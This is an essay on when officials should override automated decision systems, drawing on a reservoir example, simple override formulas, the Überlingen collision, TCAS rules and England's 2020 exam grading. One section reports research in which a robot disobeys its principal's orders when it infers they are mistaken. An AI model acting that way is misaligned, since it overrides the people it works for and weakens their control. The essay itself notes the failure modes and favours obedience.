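An engineer who keeps the gates shut against the planning system's advice has used public power, though she may think she is just being careful. If the dam is failing, the townspeople will suffer for it. Overrides can be as bad as any other official act. A manager whose benefits office is over budget might reverse the system's more generous awards of home care and call them errors. A tired official might reverse an award because she misread the file. Prejudice can also affect overrides, as it seems to have done among Kentucky's bail judges. If the system was right, even an honest and careful override leaves somebody with a worse decision.

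### One surprising output

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, which the engineers' records put at 40% for outputs that look absurd to them. Compared with ignoring the output, following it gains *B* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Following it therefore gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

If a mistaken release would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, the threshold is 50%, and the engineers should keep the water. But suppose they could make a smaller release and buy most of the water back from a neighbouring reservoir if the release proved to be a mistake, making *L* only a quarter of *B*. The threshold would fall to 20%, and they should make the smaller release, even though the recommendation is still more likely to be wrong than right.

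Whether the engineers need a better estimate of *p* also depends on the threshold. The confidence interval for the 40% figure ran from about 22% to 61%. The threshold for the smaller release is 20%, which is below the whole interval, so the uncertainty hardly matters. If the threshold is 50%, which is inside the interval, the uncertainty matters a lot, and the engineers should spend their remaining time inspecting the gauges.

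*B* and *L* depend on values as well as facts. If a correct release would save the town and a mistaken one would ruin a harvest, *B* might be 20 times *L*, and a 5% chance that the system is right would be enough. The authority's board should set the ratio beforehand, at least roughly, because an engineer who picks it after seeing the output can choose one that supports what she already wanted to do. The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, so the authority may still owe the farmer compensation for a release that passes the test.

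### A standing power to override

Public bodies more often have to decide whether reviewers should be able to reverse a system's outputs at all. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of its right outputs that they wrongly reverse. Each error they catch avoids a loss of *L*, and each right output they reverse gives up a gain of *B*. The power improves outcomes when

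*e* · *c* · *L* > (1 − *e*) · *f* · *B*

Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers catch half of its errors but also reverse 5% of its right outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, they correct 10 of the 20 wrong ones and spoil 49 of the 980 right ones. If *L* equals *B*, the power to override does nearly five times as much harm as good. If *L* is ten times *B*, the 10 corrections are worth 100 right outputs, about twice the 49 that reviewers spoil, so the power is worth having.

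These reviewers do harm, even though they leave 95% of the right outputs alone, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The balance gets worse as the system improves. If its error rate fell to 0.5%, the same reviewers would correct two or three errors in every 1,000 outputs and spoil about 50 right ones, so the power to override would do more harm than good even if *L* were ten times *B*. A power that was justified when an agency gave it to its staff may therefore stop being justified, even if the staff do their job as well as before.

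The agency could narrow the override power instead of abolishing it. If the valley's engineers rejected only the 20 outputs they found absurd, they would correct 12 errors and overrule 8 correct outputs, which is an improvement even if *L* equals *B*. This works only if they don't gradually start calling any output they dislike absurd, as Meehl feared people would stretch exceptions.

An agency could also require a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's verdict, to agree before it overrides an output. If both are as good as the reviewers above and their mistakes are independent, together they correct 5 errors and spoil between 2 and 3 right outputs. That also passes when *L* equals *B*, but it leaves 15 errors standing instead of 10. When *L* is ten times *B*, a single reviewer does slightly better than two, because missing an error then does so much harm. Two reviewers with the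 same training would share some of their mistakes, so an agency should expect less from a second opinion than these figures suggest.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the computer scientists Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the same trade-off from the machine's side. In their model, a person who knows what she wants gives a robot a series of orders, but some of them are mistaken. The robot isn't told what she wants, but it can infer this from her orders.

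The value of each possible action to the person giving orders is a weighted sum of the action's features. She chooses an order with probability proportional to exp(value/*β*), so better orders are more likely, and a larger *β* means more mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from her past orders and takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if she ordered something else.

If a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders and makes the best use of those orders, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. An obedient robot repeats all of her mistakes, so the first robot does better unless she makes none. When she makes more mistakes, the first robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying. If she insists that it obey, she gives up the chance of results better than her own.

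The result can reverse if the model leaves out something she cares about. In the researchers' simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Suppose the valley's planning system takes account of floods, harvests and water prices, but not an old burial ground beside the river. The engineers keep rejecting releases that would flood the graves. The system's model can treat these rejections only as mistakes about floods, harvests or prices, so if the system could overrule the engineers, it would flood the graves.

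Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this problem. The robot obeys all of its first few orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about what she wants. The kind of learner they recommend should nearly always agree with a single order. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the robot's model is missing something, in which case it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when nothing was missing.

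An agency could apply this idea by letting officials make every decision for the first few months, then looking for decisions that no weighting of the system's goals could explain. The system's accuracy record might not reveal a missing goal. If the authority scores the system only on floods and harvests, a water release that covered the burial ground would count as a success.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. This is a good argument for keeping some human power over a system whose goals may be incomplete. It is a weaker argument for giving that power to any particular official, because the model assumes that the person giving orders knows what is good and wants it. The engineer doesn't own the reservoir, and if she rejects releases because they mean working at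 weekends, an obedient system serves her interests instead of the public's, unless someone also checks her overrides.

### When pilots have to follow the machine

Aviation limits overrides more than most fields do, largely because of an accident in southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a cargo Boeing with a crew of two were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. He noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend, according to the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

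Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the instruction. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

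The Tupolev's crew overrode TCAS, but their rules conflicted. European guidance was to follow TCAS, while the Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to air traffic control. It would therefore be unfair to judge the crew as if they had broken a clear rule. Learmount, writing for Flight International, found pilots at several Western airlines who said they would probably have obeyed the controller too, although they knew this went against their procedures.

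In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, and international rules now require this. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, makes an exception only if following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. It also forbids pilots to do the opposite of what TCAS advises. While pilots are following TCAS, the controller is not responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart.

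Several conditions make this rule defensible, and the reservoir meets few of them:

| Condition | Collision avoidance | The dry-season release |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the goal | Everyone wants to avoid a collision | Farmers and townspeople value a harvest differently |
| The system has better information than the person who might overrule it | It tracks nearby aircraft more quickly and accurately than the controller's radar | It may be relying on a broken gauge |
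| Tests cover the situation | Engineers have simulated huge numbers of encounters | The system may never have handled such a season |
| An override disrupts what others are doing | The other crew is following a matching instruction | Nobody else is acting on a matching plan |
| There is no time to check | The crews had about 35 seconds | The engineers have until the season starts |
| The exceptions are few and written in advance | Stall, windshear and ground warnings come first | The authority has written none |

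A safety notice reported by FlightGlobal makes the comparison with the controller's radar and adds that a pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 simulated encounters with the current version of TCAS. When both crews responded, the risk of a near collision was 1.59% of the risk without the system. This test came long after the rule, so it supports keeping the rule more than it explains why regulators adopted it.

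With TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, coordinating the instructions to both aircraft matters as much as their accuracy. A judge who wrongly overrides a bail tool makes one bad decision, but a pilot who descends when instructed to climb moves towards an aircraft that is descending to avoid a collision, making the other crew's correct response dangerous.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, objected to requiring pilots to obey TCAS. In *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004), he points out that following TCAS helped cause the collision. If the Boeing had ignored its TCAS instruction and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet below it. TCAS can also reverse an instruction that isn't working, but the two aircraft descended together without meeting its criteria for a reversal, which Ladkin considers faulty. Researchers had proved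 TCAS's method correct for two aircraft but not for every arrangement of three.

Ladkin also shows that the Tupolev's descent could have been rational. The controller had mistakenly said the other traffic was to the right, while the crew could see the Boeing on their left. A perfectly logical captain could have inferred that a third aircraft, which he couldn't see, was at his own height or above, and decided that climbing was more dangerous than descending. Ladkin calls it "at best premature" to require pilots to follow a system before anyone knows when it fails.

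He was right about the fault. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) lists Überlingen as an example of a safety problem in TCAS itself. It estimates that this problem and one other exposed European airspace to a risk of about one collision every three years, and says that a new version, 7.1, offered solutions to both. But a fault justifies overriding the system in the cockpit only if pilots can recognise when it is occurring. The Tupolev's captain had a few seconds to decide, and the controller had given him a false report. In the terms of the second rule, pilots in his position would probably catch few of the system's errors and reverse many of its correct instructions. Engineers with months to study the recordings could find the fault and fix it for everyone.

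Despite the rule, pilots often fail to follow TCAS instructions correctly. In 2020 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, analysed a year of radar data. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, reports that on the strictest method crews followed only 38% of instructions correctly and did the opposite of 34%. Even on a more lenient method, they failed to follow 45% correctly. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL accepted that the study was "not well placed" to show directly whether safety had suffered. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot now carries out the instruction, which makes TCAS less like advice and more like a binding output. The crew must still watch the manoeuvre and take over if the autopilot doesn't perform it properly.

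### The exam grades of 2020

Pilots lost most of their freedom to override TCAS in individual encounters, whereas the British government abandoned an entire system for grading students. Students in England could not sit their exams during the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to adjust the grades. All four UK nations used broadly similar methods that combined teachers' judgements with earlier results, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

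Ofqual designed its model to keep grades in line with previous years. In large classes, this tied students' grades to their school's past results. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for several years, the best student there would struggle to get it, however good she was. The model had too little data on small classes, which were more common in private schools. Students in those classes largely kept the grades their teachers gave them, which tended to be more generous.

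Ofqual's chair, Taylor (2020), wrote on 9 August in *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* that he expected the vast majority of grades to be within one grade of the teachers' assessments. A-level results came out four days later, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had submitted. After protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the system on 17 August. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one (FE News, *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020*, 2020).

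Education secretary Williamson (2020) said in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. This is the right kind of reason for a system override. The fault was in how the model treated every large class, so correcting grades one at a time would have helped the students who appealed without fixing the cause.

The students never sat the exams, so nobody can say how accurate the grades were. But the complaint didn't depend on accuracy. A strong student at a weak school could accept that the model's national totals were right and still object that her own grade reflected the work of earlier students at her school.

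The replacement also had faults. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which made the grades less useful to universities and employers. Students with strict teachers gained less than those with generous ones. Williamson knew about this risk, since he had earlier said that using teacher assessment "degrades every single exam result", according to Tes (2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that fear of a backlash would make public bodies less willing to use statistical models, including useful ones.

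The override still seems justified, because the government had no time to build a better model and the calculated grades penalised students for something they could not change. Its main failing was that it came so late. Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades two days before England published its A-level results. If ministers had prepared an alternative in July, they might have corrected the most generous teachers' grades without tying students' results to their school's past performance.

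### What should an official have to show?

The two rules help to decide whether an override is likely to do good. They don't say who may make it or what that person owes to the people affected. The earlier arguments about legitimacy and accountability suggest five further conditions, which apply differently to the two kinds of override:

| Condition | Case override | System override |
|---|---|---|
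| Authority | The law gives this official the decision | The body that adopted the system decides, or a court does |
| Stated reasons | A specific fact or argument about this case | Evidence of a fault across many cases, or in the system's goal |
| A record | The output, the change and the reason, written down before anyone knows the result | The version withdrawn, how it performed and what replaced it |
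| Review of results | Reviewers study together all the overrides made for the same reason | Reviewers compare the replacement with the system |
| Equal treatment | Other people with the same relevant facts get the same change | People the system has already wronged can have their cases reopened |

Authority is the easiest condition to check, but it is the weakest evidence that an override is legitimate. Williamson had it, and so did the Tupolev's captain, since the international rules of the time left the final decision to the commander. Requiring authority could also prevent a clerk who notices an impossible score from acting on it. She should be able to pause the decision and pass it to somebody who can change it, because a short pause usually does much less harm than a wrong reversal.

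Stated reasons are useful only if they are hard to invent. "The claimant's circumstances are exceptional" would fit almost any file, while "the claimant was in hospital from 3 to 19 March" is something another official can check. If an agency asks for reasons only from officials who override, following the system may take one click while rejecting it takes a page of writing, and busy officials will then follow it even when they have good grounds to object. The agency should therefore also ask for a reason when an official follows a surprising output. It needn't do so for ordinary outputs, because that would give reviewers too much paperwork.

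In an emergency, people can act first and give their reasons afterwards. Under the UK CAA rule, pilots who leave their assigned path must inform the controller as soon as their workload allows. Airlines then check the flight data. Under guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), they should check whether the crew filed a report and responded in time. Few benefit claims need a decision within 35 seconds, so a welfare office can rarely justify giving its reasons late.

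Reviewing results is the hardest condition to meet, because an agency has to estimate *c* and *f*, and errors are rare. If a system made 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers caught 10 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The agency may also never discover some of the errors. It can get a better estimate by mixing in test cases with known answers, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into screeners' X-rays. If reviewers accept most of the planted errors, their power to override does little good, however conscientious their written reasons look. Planted cases have to resemble real errors, though, and they can't test whether reviewers would catch kinds of error that nobody has anticipated.

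Equal treatment protects people who don't know to complain. Suppose an official cancels a penalty for a late form because the claimant was in hospital. Forty other claimants may have missed the deadline for the same reason without calling the office. The official's reason applies to them too, so the agency should look for them. If such cases keep coming up, the agency should add hospital stays to the rules the system applies. An official who would not make the same exception for the next person in the same situation is probably showing favouritism.

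An override can meet all five conditions and still be a mistake, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. It can also be correct but illegitimate. A manager who blocks a payment because the applicant was rude to him has abused his power, even if the system had in fact miscalculated the payment.

### Limiting case overrides while keeping system overrides

Aviation shows that a community can restrict overrides of individual instructions and still keep the power to change the system. Pilots normally may not reject an instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, but regulators can change the system, as they did when they required version 7.1. A crew can also switch the instructions off in conditions the rules specify in advance, such as when an engine failure has reduced the aircraft's ability to climb.

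There is a good case for copying this arrangement when the second rule shows that reviewers do more harm than good. The people who decide whether to withdraw a system can use evidence from thousands of cases, and they usually have more time than an official with one file. They are also less likely to know the person who benefits. Prejudice against one claimant is less likely to affect a decision about a whole system, although ministers can have selfish reasons for those decisions too.

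But a system override is a crude remedy, because it removes the system's good decisions along with its bad ones. In the earlier example of two benefits offices, it would have led to far more mistakes. It also tends to come late. A claimant who loses her home care in January gains little if the agency withdraws the system in November. And because withdrawing a system embarrasses the people who chose it, they may wait until the harm is a public scandal.

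Case overrides also provide evidence for system overrides. If 50 officials reverse the same kind of output for the same reason, somebody should review the system. An agency that forbids all reversals loses this warning unless officials have another way to object. It could let them record an objection without changing the output, and require a review once it receives a set number of objections for the same reason. Somebody outside the team that runs the system would have to do the review, because the team might carry on regardless, as Robodebt's managers did despite the tribunal rulings against them.

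The better arrangement depends on the decision. For traffic signals or collision avoidance, an agency can reasonably let officials object and leave changes to the people who maintain the system. When someone could lose her home or her children, the agency should let reviewers override individual decisions even if they make some mistakes, because she cannot wait for a pattern to emerge across other people's cases. Her case may also depend on a moral judgement that the system's designers could not have specified. For decisions between these extremes, an agency could let an official suspend an output for a few days while a second reviewer looks at it. This would protect the claimant from an obvious mistake without letting one person's impression decide the case.

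### Can people keep the skill to override?

All this assumes that people can still recognise a bad output. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might be unable to. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people to handle the rest, including emergencies. People then get little practice at the ordinary work that would have prepared them for emergencies. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

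Reviewers quickly lose practice at spotting errors as a system improves. An official who sees 20 outputs a day from a system that is wrong 2% of the time meets an error about every two and a half working days. If the system improves until it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she meets one about every 50 working days, and she may not notice it. Suppose this loss of practice cuts the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 20%. If *L* is ten times *B*, an override power that was worth having would now do more harm than good, even at the original 2% error rate.

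Doctors may already have lost some skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes could explain some of the drop. But the doctors had used the AI for only a few months, a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn.

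Pilot training offers a partial answer. TCAS instructions are rare, so IFALPA recommends regular practice that includes unexpected instructions, to reproduce the shock of a real event. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS but had never flown realistic full-flight exercises in a simulator. Agencies could similarly plant errors for reviewers to find, which would give them practice and measure how many they catch. They could also have officials decide a sample of real cases before seeing the system's output. This takes staff time but doesn't make anyone's decision worse, since the official can still look at the output before the decision takes effect.

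A system override requires a different skill, which is running the service without the system. The people who know how may have retired, and the records they used may no longer exist. On the night of the Überlingen collision, technicians had put Zurich's radar into a fallback mode that removed a visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The controller was qualified and had done the job for years, but he was working without some of the tools it had come to depend on. He did not know that the visual warning was missing, and his main telephone lines were down as well.

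A government that wants the option of withdrawing a system therefore has to practice working without it. The valley's engineers could run the reservoir themselves for a few weeks each year, in a season when mistakes do little harm, with the system's recommendations sealed until afterwards. They would find out which gauges they can no longer read by hand and which of their colleagues can still plan a release. If none of them can plan one, the authority's legal power to switch the system off would be of little use in a drought.
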